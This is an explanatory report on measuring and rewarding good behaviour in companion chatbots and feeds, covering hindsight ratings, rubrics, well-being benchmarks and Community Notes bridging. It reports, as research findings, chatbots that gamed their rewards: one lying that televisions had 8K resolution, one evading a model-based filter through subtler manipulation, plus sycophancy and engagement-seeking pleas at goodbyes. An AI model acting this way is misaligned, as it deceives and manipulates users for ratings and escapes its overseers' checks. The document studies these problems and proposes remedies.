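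Developers could ask outsiders to do the rating instead, but outsiders' ratings don't measure the same thing as users' own. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examines 5,000 user-rated conversations with assistants that guide people through manual tasks. The users' ratings clustered at 1 and 5, probably because people mostly rated very good or very bad experiences. On feeds, by contrast, platforms get mostly 4s and 5s. Three annotators then read the transcripts and rated them from the user's point of view. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with each other but at only 0.24 with the users' own.

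Users who had completed their task gave the highest ratings, averaging 4.17, but an outsider can't see whether the task worked. An outsider's distance might help in judging a flattering reply, as it did for the Reddit users who judged the disputes, but the user knows more about whether a reply meant to comfort them did so.

Predicting the answers of people who were never asked is also harder when an AI system has written the text. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, studied the AI-written summaries that search engines now show above their results. In ordinary search, spending more than 30 seconds on a linked page suggests that the person is satisfied. When the link is below a summary, the same visit may mean that the summary failed to answer the question, or that it made the person curious to read more. They trained a language model to interpret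 each action in context before predicting the satisfaction score, and it outperformed older methods on two sets of real searches. Long conversations with a companion chatbot are ambiguous in the same way, so a similar method might help, but this is an extrapolation from search.

### Asking again later

The simplest remedy is to ask for ratings later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) describes a study in which people rated their conversations with a language model at the time and again at a follow-up. Trust was the only dimension on which the two sets of ratings differed significantly, and only just (p = 0.045). Most of the trust ratings that changed went down. Only 71 of the 182 conversations have both ratings, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

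The participants' reasons for changing their minds are more useful than the averages. Some had tried the advice and seen the result, for example by running code the model had written. Others had checked a claim. Some reconsidered an answer they had accepted after coming across a related conversation, a message from a colleague or an article.

In each case, something happened between the two ratings that corrected the first one. After a quarrel, that correction may never come. Someone whom a chatbot has talked out of apologizing doesn't find out how the friend would have responded, and may blame the friend's silence on stubbornness. A second rating a week later could then be as high as the first. Delayed ratings should work better for advice that the user can check, such as how to prepare for a job interview. Delay also makes credit assignment harder, because a rating that arrives a week later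 applies to a whole conversation.

### Rating after the outcome is known

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, made the outcome part of the rating. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main task was shopping advice. The chatbot could see a table of product features that the customer could not, and the customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's real benefit as follows:

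- −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement
- 0 for buying nothing
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who paid $1,000 when a suitable television cost $800 would score 0.8.

The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation. They trained another on ratings given after a simulated purchase, when the rater had learned whether the product met the requirement. In training, a larger language model played the customer and supplied the outcomes. The two ratings estimate different things:

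immediate rating ≈ E[benefit | what the customer believes after the chat]

hindsight rating ≈ E[benefit | what the simulation shows]

By raising the customer's hopes, the chatbot can raise the immediate rating but not the hindsight rating, because the simulated television has the same resolution however the chatbot described it. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation has errors, so long as they don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

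When a chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real benefit fell below zero. In one example, this chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that none of the options had it.

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots, trained in these ways, on 200 people. Participants chose from a short menu of questions, decided whether to buy, and afterwards learned whether their purchase was suitable.

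| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the chat, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. A company that ran an A/B test on those ratings would have found no reason to prefer the honest one, and would have picked the other if it had looked only at the averages.

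The training also had a small effect outside shopping. On a standard benchmark, the sycophancy score (lower is better) was 0.685 for the original model, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight.

Companionship is much harder to simulate. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and the researchers' simulation could draw on the product table. To simulate how a friend will react to an apology, a model would have only the user's one-sided account of the quarrel. If that model also tends to side with the user, it will predict that standing firm turns out well, and the chatbot will be rewarded for recommending it. Both models would then err in the same direction, and a separate simulation would lose most of its advantage. This is an inference, but Cheng and colleagues' results for 11 models make it plausible. Many conversations with a companion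 also involve no decision, so there is no outcome to simulate.

Using real outcomes would avoid the first problem. An app could ask the user a few days later how a quarrel turned out, just as it could ask about a phone call the user had rehearsed. This would produce far fewer labels than simulation, but even a few hundred could show whether a simulation's predictions were accurate.

### Choosing a better question

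Cheng and colleagues' results rule out several obvious wordings. Asking about quality would favour the affirming chatbot, and so would asking whether it was truthful or had integrity, since their measure of trust included both. According to the preprint, participants described the affirming chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the disapproving one. Asking people whether they would come back looks worst. It produced the largest gain for flattery in the live chats, and it is close to the wording that best predicted retention on video.

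A survey question might work better if it asked about what flattery leaves out. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. A survey could ask whether the reply helped the user understand the other person's view, or whether the user would be comfortable letting that person read the reply. Both questions are guesses at what would work, and the second might penalize replies that rightly warn someone about an abusive partner.

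A developer could easily test such questions, though, by randomly assigning people to an affirming or a more candid chatbot, asking different groups different questions, and keeping the wordings on which the candid one scores higher. Facebook seems to have chosen its "good for the world" question in a similar way. Former employees have said the company picked it because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. To do the same, a chatbot developer would first need a way to identify good advice that doesn't rely on how much the user liked it.

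## Quality scores that do not depend on the user's reaction

A quality score measures an item against a fixed standard, so a post gets the same score whoever sees it. Clicks and survey answers depend on the user, and a chatbot can influence the user. A chatbot rewarded on a quality score instead would gain nothing by convincing someone that a bad reply was good.

### How feeds score quality

Cunningham and colleagues describe three ways to produce these scores. Paid raters can grade items by hand, as Google's do for search results. A platform can train a classifier on human labels, which lets it score far more posts than people could read. For example, YouTube predicts whether a video is "sensationalistic tabloid content", and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Simple rules also work for some purposes. Facebook has used a website's organic traffic as a measure of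 quality, presumably because a site that people reach only through Facebook posts is more likely to be clickbait.

Many people at the workshop on ranking signals had found that quality scores tended to fall as predicted engagement rose, especially for political and health content and for reshared posts. In 2019, an internal Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to score as low quality under the company's own system. Copied content may be one reason. Another analysis that year found that administrators outside the US, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular US pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. They mainly reposted material that had already drawn a strong response. This takes little effort, and a model that predicts engagement does not penalize a post for being copied.

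It is hard to measure how much quality and engagement conflict on a live feed. Suppose the two are unrelated across all available posts, and the feed shows any post whose quality and engagement scores add up to at least 10. A post with an engagement score of 9 needs a quality score of only 1, while a post with an engagement score of 3 needs a 7. So among the posts people see, the more engaging ones will tend to have lower quality scores, purely because of how the feed selects posts.

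In the 2020 experiments, switching users to a chronological feed raised the share of untrustworthy content by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. This doesn't show that engagement ranking favours trustworthy posts, because the ranking that the chronological feed replaced also included quality terms.

### Two tests that changed direction

Most platforms give quality scores substantial weight, which suggests that they accept some short-term loss of engagement. Two long tests indicate that they may recover it. Facebook gave a random group of users a ranking with fewer quality terms. The most important terms were those against clickbait and "ad farms", pages that exist mainly to show advertisements. YouTube tested the opposite change, lowering the ranking of videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style.

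| Test | Early result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, fewer quality terms | After one month, impressions up about 0.4% | After two years, lower overall activity |
| YouTube, tabloid-style videos demoted | After three weeks, watch time down 0.5% | After three months, watch time had recovered and risen above the holdout group's |

In both tests, better quality reduced use at first and increased it later, probably because people are slow to change their habits.

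There is little public evidence about either test. Cunningham and colleagues take Facebook's first result from a leaked document and its second from a 2023 book by Jeff Horwitz. The YouTube figures come from a quotation in a 2017 book by John Doerr. Neither later result has a published size. Both tests also measured use rather than well-being, so they support the commercial case for quality but don't show whether users were better off.

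A launch test of one or two weeks would have given the wrong answer in both cases. To see how long the wrong answer can last, suppose that removing quality terms raises activity by 0.45% at first, and that this effect falls by 0.05 percentage points each month. These numbers are invented, except for the resulting gain of 0.4% after one month. A seven-day test would show a gain of about 0.44%. The effect would reach zero after nine months, but the earlier gains would keep total activity since the change ahead until month 18.

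Meta tested each new version of its companion characters for seven days. Nie and colleagues show cumulative engagement rising across versions, but say that model updates don't account for all of the rise. Keeping a group of users on an early version for a year would have shown how much of the rise came from the updates. Chai followed new users for 30 days, which is much better, although Facebook's test still showed an effect in the wrong direction after a month.

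Longer tests would mainly catch faults that users eventually notice, as they do with clickbait. Even a two-year test of user activity could favour a companion that flatters its users.

### Scoring replies against a rubric

For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent of a quality score is a grade against written principles or a rubric, which lists criteria and describes what passes and fails. Human experts can do the grading, or a language model can act as judge. The judge reads the conversation, the reply and one criterion, then returns a verdict such as "present" or "absent". A developer can turn the verdicts into a number and use it as a reward, directly or by training a reward model to predict it.

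Even under a fixed standard, the right reply depends on the user. "You should call your sister" can be good advice for a lonely user, but it is terrible advice if the sister abuses them. Judging a chatbot's reply therefore requires more information about the user than detecting spam in a feed does, and often the only information available is what the user has said.

Using a model to grade every training reply is practical, but the model may share the chatbot's blind spots and is open to reward hacking. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, for example, the chatbot got past a model-based filter by switching from lies to subtler manipulation.

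### Benchmarks of companion behaviour

Researchers who test chatbots have already written many of the criteria a companionship rubric would need. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used 53 detailed Reddit posts about emotionally significant relationships with AI to identify behaviours such as naming the chatbot, confiding grief and preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote 368 messages illustrating 31 of these behaviours. A fourth model, Qwen-3, rated eight traits in each tested chatbot's reply as low, medium or high.

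Four of the traits reinforce companionship: agreeing excessively, claiming human-like qualities, trying to keep the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people. The other four maintain boundaries: suggesting human support, admitting that the chatbot is no substitute for a professional, mentioning its limits as a program, and declining a human role.

All four chatbots tested in 2025, now old models, reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did so most and Microsoft's Phi-4 least. Claude-4 Sonnet was the most likely to decline a human role when users expressed intimacy, but among the least likely to set boundaries when users disclosed a vulnerability. OpenAI's o3-mini set more boundaries in those conversations. A single overall score would have hidden this difference.

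INTIMA's traits would need some changes before a developer could use them as a reward. Longer replies were more likely to show any of the traits, so a chatbot could raise its boundary score by adding a paragraph of disclaimers. The verdicts also came from one judge, while *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used the same measures with a panel of three models. The panel gave three different ratings in only about 1.57% of cases, which suggests the ratings are fairly repeatable, though all three models could make the same mistake.

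Building Humane Technology's HumaneBench tests how well a chatbot's good behaviour withstands instructions to disregard users' well-being. According to TechCrunch's *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human well-being*, every model scored higher when told to prioritize well-being, but 67% became actively harmful when told to disregard it. In the November 2025 results, GPT-5 scored highest on prioritizing long-term well-being, at 0.99, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.89. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash tied for the lowest score on respecting users' attention and being honest, at −0.94. ForkLog lists four of the 15 models as maintaining their good behaviour under pressure: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

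This matters for companion apps because they usually give a general model their own instructions. A model that behaves well by default could behave badly once an app tells it to play a jealous girlfriend. *Can AI Be Humane?*, an event page about the results, says that nearly every model struggled to respect users' attention, and takes this as a sign that companies train models to maximize engagement. The test can't show why the models behave this way, since they could learn the same habits from their training text or from raters who like follow-up questions.

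ImpactBench is the newest and broadest of these benchmarks. It launched in October 2026 (Tech and Social Cohesion, *Reading the Label on AI*, 2026) and combines 809 measures from 26 existing benchmarks (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*). For each measure, a language model plays a teenager in three situations and an adult in three, pursuing a hidden goal that puts pressure on the chatbot. Running ten chatbots through all six situations for every measure produced 48,540 conversations, and another model judged each one.

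| ImpactBench result, ten models | Share of tests passed |
| --- | --- |
| Showed a desirable behaviour | 68.7% |
| Avoided an undesirable behaviour | 53.1% |
| Avoided pet names and endearments in emotional conversations | 13.3% |
| Avoided soliciting continued engagement in emotional conversations | 1.7% |

The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding harm and 15.9 points for being helpful. With teenagers, the models were 20 points less likely to give emotional support that didn't encourage dependence.

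These results come from stress tests, so they don't estimate how often the behaviours occur in ordinary use. The 1.7% pass rate is so low that the criterion may be failing harmless closing questions as well as manipulative ones. If the rate is roughly right, though, choosing the best of several drafts would hardly help. Four independent drafts would include an acceptable one only about 7% of the time, so the developer would have to change what the chatbot writes.

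Some failures also built up over a conversation. In an example from MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a model gave a balanced framework for deciding on a job offer, then, when the user pressed for an answer, told them to turn it down. A judge that scores replies one at a time could miss this.

### What a companionship rubric could contain

The criteria in the table come from INTIMA's traits and from the experiments on flattery and goodbyes. The last column is a guess at how a chatbot might learn to exploit each criterion during training.

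| Criterion | A reply fails if it | How a chatbot could game it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty about itself | Claims human feelings or a human life | Repeats that it is an AI in every reply |
| Honesty with the user | Endorses a harmful plan in order to please | Disagrees only about trivial things |
| Respect for a goodbye | Pleads, or hints that it has more to say | Ends conversations before the user wants to |
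| Support for other relationships | Presents itself as better than friends or family | Adds "talk to a friend" to every reply |
| Limits of its expertise | Acts as the user's doctor or therapist | Refers every worry to a professional |

The goodbye criterion is probably the easiest to apply, because the user has said they want to leave and a judge can see from the text whether the chatbot accepted that. Flourish, the wellness app in the audit of goodbyes, already met this standard.

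A rubric made only of things to avoid would reward a bland chatbot, since a reply of "I see" breaks none of these rules. The rubric also needs criteria for being helpful, such as whether the reply responds to what the user said. If a developer averages the criteria, a reply that pleads with the user to stay but is otherwise fine would score 80%, because it passes four of the five criteria in the table. The developer could instead fail any reply that doesn't respect a goodbye, whatever its other scores.

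### Training on a fixed standard

Meta's work on its characters partly tests training on a written standard, although the standard was the character's description rather than the user's welfare. Annotators mildly challenged the chatbot to see whether it would stay in character. They marked replies that broke the description and wrote a better one if both candidate replies failed. Violations fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. On a broader set of conversations, they fell less, from about 27% in version 1 to 16% in version 15.

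Nie and colleagues conclude that engagement and instruction-following need not conflict. Engagement rose over the same period, but they report no live test that isolates the effect of this training. People who have chosen a character also presumably enjoy it more when it stays in character. A rule about letting users leave would reduce the number of messages more directly, so Meta's result is weak evidence about the tradeoff between that rule and engagement.

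Meta's other standards show how much a quality score depends on who writes the standard. Meta tracks "preachy" replies as a fault, and their share, as rated by a model, fell from about 25% to under 18% over the 15 versions. Meta also reports a "non-preachy rate" of 92.6%, which would mean only 7.4% of replies were preachy. The two measures evidently used different definitions or samples, and using one as the training reward could produce a noticeably different chatbot from using the other.

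Meta's standard could also conflict with INTIMA's, which gives credit for suggesting human support, because a judge looking for preachiness could mark down the same suggestion. A developer who used both would need to specify when the suggestion is acceptable, perhaps by allowing it once, when the user has mentioned being lonely, and counting repetition as a fault.

### Whose idea of a good life

Deciding what counts as preachy or too attached means deciding how people ought to live, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot company should do that. Some users may want a companion that uses pet names and asks about their evening. ImpactBench would count the pet names against it, and INTIMA would treat some friendly follow-up questions as attempts to retain the user. Experts also disagree with each other. On ImpactBench, the majority view of an outside expert panel matched the automated judge's in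 83.3% of cases, but agreement among the experts ranged from 0.121 to 0.538, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

The objection is strongest against broad standards, such as rewarding a chatbot for steering people towards a fuller social life, and much weaker against narrow ones. A rule that the chatbot must accept a goodbye can be applied without deciding what makes a good friendship, and it protects the user's stated wish from the company's interest in a longer chat. A rule that the chatbot must be honest about being an AI is similar, at least outside role-play that the user has asked for. However, a chatbot could meet narrow standards in every reply while someone gradually gives up their evenings to talk to it.

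Developers can also publish the standard and let outsiders contest it. ImpactBench publishes each measure's definition, the transcripts and the verdicts, and lets readers decide which areas matter most to them. Anyone with relevant expertise or experience can propose a measure. MIT Media Lab asks contributors for messages that should elicit the behaviour, a yes-or-no question for the judge, and examples of replies that do and don't show the behaviour. This detail lets people object to a particular line instead of to the general idea of a "healthy" chatbot.

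Users could then change some of the criteria. An adult might allow endearments or turn off suggestions to see friends, while the rules on goodbyes and harmful plans stayed in place. Some fixed minimum seems necessary, because HumaneBench found that many models became harmful after a simple instruction to disregard well-being, and a user in distress could give the same instruction. Most people would probably never change the settings, as on social feeds, so the company's defaults would still shape most conversations. The company would have just as much influence without a rubric, since Meta's annotators already follow its guidelines when deciding which reply is more engaging.

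## Approval from people who usually disagree

A bridging signal is high only when people who usually disagree with each other approve of the same item. It depends on ordinary raters, whereas a quality score depends on whoever writes the standard. The best-known example is Community Notes, which Twitter, now X, launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. De, Slaughter and colleagues report in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) that Facebook, Instagram, Threads and TikTok have adopted similar systems.

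### How Community Notes scores a note

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm, which predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall mean, iᵤ is the rater's leniency and iₙ is the note's general approval. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint, fᵤ, by the note's viewpoint, fₙ, which raises the prediction when the two have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. The algorithm estimates all of these numbers together from the ratings, with no information about anyone's politics, so a "viewpoint" is whatever single dimension best accounts for who agrees with whom.

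Recommender systems normally use the last term to find items that suit each person. Community Notes leaves it out of the final score and ranks notes by general approval alone.

Suppose nine raters have a viewpoint of +1 and one has a viewpoint of −1, and ignore the mean and the raters' leniency.

| | Rating from the nine | Rating from the one | Average | Item's viewpoint | General approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
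| Item X | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Item Y | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

For item X, general approval plus viewpoint must equal 1, and general approval minus viewpoint must equal 0, so both are 0.5. For item Y, the sum and the difference are both 0.8, so its viewpoint is 0 and its general approval is 0.8. Y therefore scores higher on general approval, even though X has the higher average rating. In this simple version, general approval is the midpoint between the two sides' ratings, however many raters each side has. Twitter's earlier rule, which accepted a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful", would have accepted X.

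Real ratings are sparse and noisy, so the algorithm also penalizes large values. It minimizes

squared prediction errors + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

summed over the data. The penalty on general approval is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the algorithm attributes a note's support to shared viewpoint where it can. A note needs a general approval of at least 0.40 to appear. These penalties and the threshold date from 2022, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) still lists the same values.

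*Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty now has the same effect as adding about nine zero ratings from neutral raters to every note. If the viewpoint penalty scales in the same way, item X's general approval would fall from 0.5 to about 0.21 and item Y's from 0.8 to about 0.27. Y would still rank first, but with only ten ratings, neither would reach the 0.40 needed to appear. One more supporting rating from a like-minded person can lower a note's score, because the algorithm attributes more of the note's support to viewpoint. About 530,000 notes met every other core requirement but scored below 0.40.

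Community Notes can be this cautious because it can show no note when none qualifies. A chatbot has to reply, so it would have to use the best-scoring draft even if no draft had broad approval.

### What the notes achieved

In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users to compare ways of choosing notes. People who saw notes chosen by the bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The bridging algorithm's notes also seemed more helpful than those from the comparison methods, by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans.

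The 41% is probably somewhat high, since Twitter used that survey to pick the winning algorithm. A second survey, in April 2022, found a reduction of 26%, though it included notes that scored too low for Twitter to show publicly. In a live test, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts than people who didn't. That test compared notes with no notes, so it doesn't show how much the bridging method contributed.

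Facebook found a similar pattern in comments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 internal study in which content that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality, judged by signs such as less engagement with bullying and more respectful language. This is a correlation, but it suggests that even plain engagement is more informative when a platform considers who is engaging.

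### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether related ideas could improve whole feeds. They recruited 9,386 US adults who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, and randomly assigned each person to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. A browser extension rearranged the feeds on all three platforms for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. The alternatives were:

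- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments with traits such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning, as scored by a Google classifier.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same, and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
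- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests.

The main outcome was affective polarization, meaning how much better people feel about their own party's supporters than about the other party's. Stray and colleagues measured it by asking how warmly people felt towards each side and how comfortable they would be having friends on that side. They also asked whether, on each platform, people had recently had a meaningful connection, learned something useful, had a bad experience or seen content that was bad for the world. In the table, "experience" combines these answers. The first two columns of results are in standard deviations and the others are in minutes a day. A dagger marks effects with p < 0.05.

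| Ranker | Polarization | Experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | −0.22† | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | −0.14 | +0.36† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | −0.04 | +0.19 |
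| All five, as published | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | −0.20† | +0.32† |

Overall, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, although that change was not significant by itself. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's long-run growth in the US of about 0.6 degrees a year. Only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" had significant effects on polarization, though the experiment was too small to establish that they worked better than the others.

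People also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News worsened people's experience the most, though it also reduced polarization about as much as any ranker. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's summary, suggests that news about the other side may be unpleasant, and adds that the team had no real chance to test the rankers on users beforehand.

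The evidence that the experience got worse is stronger than the evidence that polarization fell. The trial's registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), lists ten primary outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. With the simplest correction for ten tests, the overall effect on experience would remain significant, but the effect on polarization would not.

None of the rankers had a detectable effect on well-being. The overall estimate was −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.037. A companion developer should not assume a signal that improves how people feel about their opponents also improves how they feel about their own lives.

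The overall figures for time spent may cover only two of the five rankers. They match the combined results for the two Uprank Bridging rankers almost exactly, and a simple average of all five would give a rise on X of only 0.13 minutes a day, not the published 0.32. The separate results for each ranker are safer to use. Four of the five show less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X, and the team says it doesn't know why.

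Diverse Approval is the exception and the ranker closest to Community Notes. It used a language model to rate each post from 1 to 5 as an average Republican and as an average Democrat would, and required at least a 3 from both. It then prioritized posts by the lower of the two scores. This is stricter than taking the midpoint, because item X in the earlier example would get 0 instead of 0.5. Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect on polarization, and it cut time on the platform X by about a sixth.

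Despite their name, the Uprank Bridging rankers scored a post's wording rather than who approved of it, so their scores are what work on feeds calls quality scores. The experiment is therefore better evidence for rewarding constructive language and reducing hostility than for rewarding approval across groups. Diverse Approval was not a clean test of rewarding such approval either, because the team never systematically checked the language model's predictions against real Republicans and Democrats.

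Stray and colleagues expect that the effects might be larger if a platform adopted one of these rankers, because the extension didn't reach phones and gave creators no reason to change what they posted. But creators could also learn to imitate whatever the classifier rewards, as publishers may have done with Facebook's comment weights. Some of the team are now building open-source ranking for Bluesky and related apps, which should make it possible to see how creators respond.

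### Moving hostile posts down, or up

An earlier experiment made a smaller change and found a similar benefit. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 US Democrats and Republicans (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. After three days with their usual feed, some participants had these posts moved down for a week, while others saw more of them.

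| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth towards the other party (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The effects on anger and sadness did not show up in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably short-lived. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, though the trial was too small to rule out modest losses.

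The 2.11 degrees measure warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees in the longer experiment measure the gap between the two parties, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The results are still reasonably consistent. Piccardi and colleagues got an effect by moving only hostile posts, and in the longer experiment Uprank Bridging had a significant effect only when it also moved toxic posts down. Neither result required measuring approval from both sides.

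### Training a language model for broad approval

Researchers have also used approval from a mixed group to shape what a language model writes. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), people wrote opinions on thousands of moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A 70-billion-parameter model then drafted statements meant to maximize expected approval across a group. More than 70% of the time, people preferred its statements to those of models that had only been given instructions. They also preferred them to statements from a version that skipped the final step of ranking the drafts.

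The researchers sometimes left out a few members' opinions without telling anyone, and those members were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement. A companion chatbot faces the same problem whenever a user describes a quarrel, because it hears only the user's side.

That experiment produced one statement for several readers. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, so it can't collect ratings from opposing sides as a public note does. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose a way to predict them instead, for models that write notes. They call it reinforcement learning from community feedback:

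1. Train a reward model on past ratings to predict how different types of people would rate a new note.
2. Use the predicted ratings to estimate the note's general approval, iₙ.
3. Use that estimate as the reward when training the language model.

(A later paper, *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), uses the same name for training on citation counts. Those measure how well a work was received overall, and need not reflect agreement between opposing groups.)

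The method depends on accurate predictions for each side. If nine in ten raters like validation, the reward model will have far less data about the remaining tenth, even though their ratings carry half the weight in the midpoint. A chatbot trained on the reward could exploit errors in the predictions for that smaller group.

Li, De and colleagues describe two ways the training could go wrong even if the predictions are good. A model might learn to write notes that are persuasive across the political spectrum but inaccurate. It might also write every note in the same bland style, which they call "optimally inoffensive". They suggest adding a reward for novelty, but in a companion chatbot that could lead to odd replies to distressed users.

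X has since put part of this into practice. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that raters' judgments now guide both the training of X's own AI note writer and the information it receives. AI writers have helped increase the number of notes that X shows broadly by 86%, mostly by writing notes for posts where no human had proposed one. This is good evidence that language models can write notes with broad approval. It doesn't show how much training on raters' judgments helped, because the AI writers also added many more notes.

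Human raters still decide which notes appear, and their time is limited. De and colleagues studied 19,146 notes that a language model drafted and then revised in response to people's suggestions. The suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when the suggestions challenged the draft's main claim. But X showed these notes less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

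AI writers are producing a growing share of the notes that raters see. According to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, eight bots write half of X's notes. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, writes that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. Community Notes is becoming a real-world test of whether a bridging score stays useful when capable models write notes to score well on it.

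### Who could disagree about a private conversation

This approach transfers most easily to political conversations. A reward based on predicted approval from both left and right would penalize the political flattery that Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned. But most companion conversations aren't about politics, so a developer would need to seek approval across some other disagreement. The three options below are proposals extrapolated from notes and feeds.

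**Raters with different tastes for validation.** A developer could have many people rate the same replies, then check whether the raters split into those who like to hear that they are right and those who don't. The invented ratings below show how bridging would handle such a split.

| | Raters who like validation | Raters who don't | General approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattering reply | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
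| Candid reply | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The candid reply wins even if people who like validation are a large majority. But if the second group gave the flattering reply 0.5 instead of 0.2, the flattering reply would have a general approval of 0.75 and would win. Bridging removes only the part of a reply's appeal that raters disagree about. If nearly everyone enjoys flattery to some degree, that shared enjoyment counts as general approval. This is a serious worry because participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred affirming replies on average, although we can't tell from an average whether some participants disliked them.

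The raters might also disagree mainly about something other than flattery. Community Notes still uses one viewpoint dimension "to avoid overfitting", according to X's documentation, quoted in *Two Fault Lines* (2026). If people who rate a companion differ mostly over reply length, a one-dimensional model would find replies whose length both groups accept and do little about flattery.

A developer could check for both problems before training anything by writing flattering and candid versions of a few hundred replies and having the same varied panel rate each one. If the flattering versions still had higher general approval, the developer would know that bridging between these raters wouldn't help.

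When a user describes a fight with their sister, the two sides are obvious. The reward could depend on how the user and the sister would each rate the reply, with the lower rating counting most. A reply that called the sister selfish would score low, and so would one that told the user to apologize for everything. This would directly reward including the other person's point of view, which Cheng and colleagues found affirming replies tended to leave out.

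But the sister isn't there to rate anything, so a reward model would have to predict her reaction from the user's one-sided account. Developers could get better data by recruiting pairs of friends or relatives who have had a disagreement, asking each for their side, and having both rate advice written from only one account. The reward model could then learn what absent people tend to object to. This data would miss many of the worst conflicts, because both people would have to be willing to take part.

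Applying the rule everywhere would also be dangerous. If the user's partner is violent, good advice may be to leave without telling him, and his predicted disapproval is no reason to change that advice. Even in milder cases, a fair reply need not be halfway between the two people's views, because one of them may be wrong. A developer would have to identify abuse and coercion first and turn off the bridging reward in those cases, and any mistake could put someone at risk.

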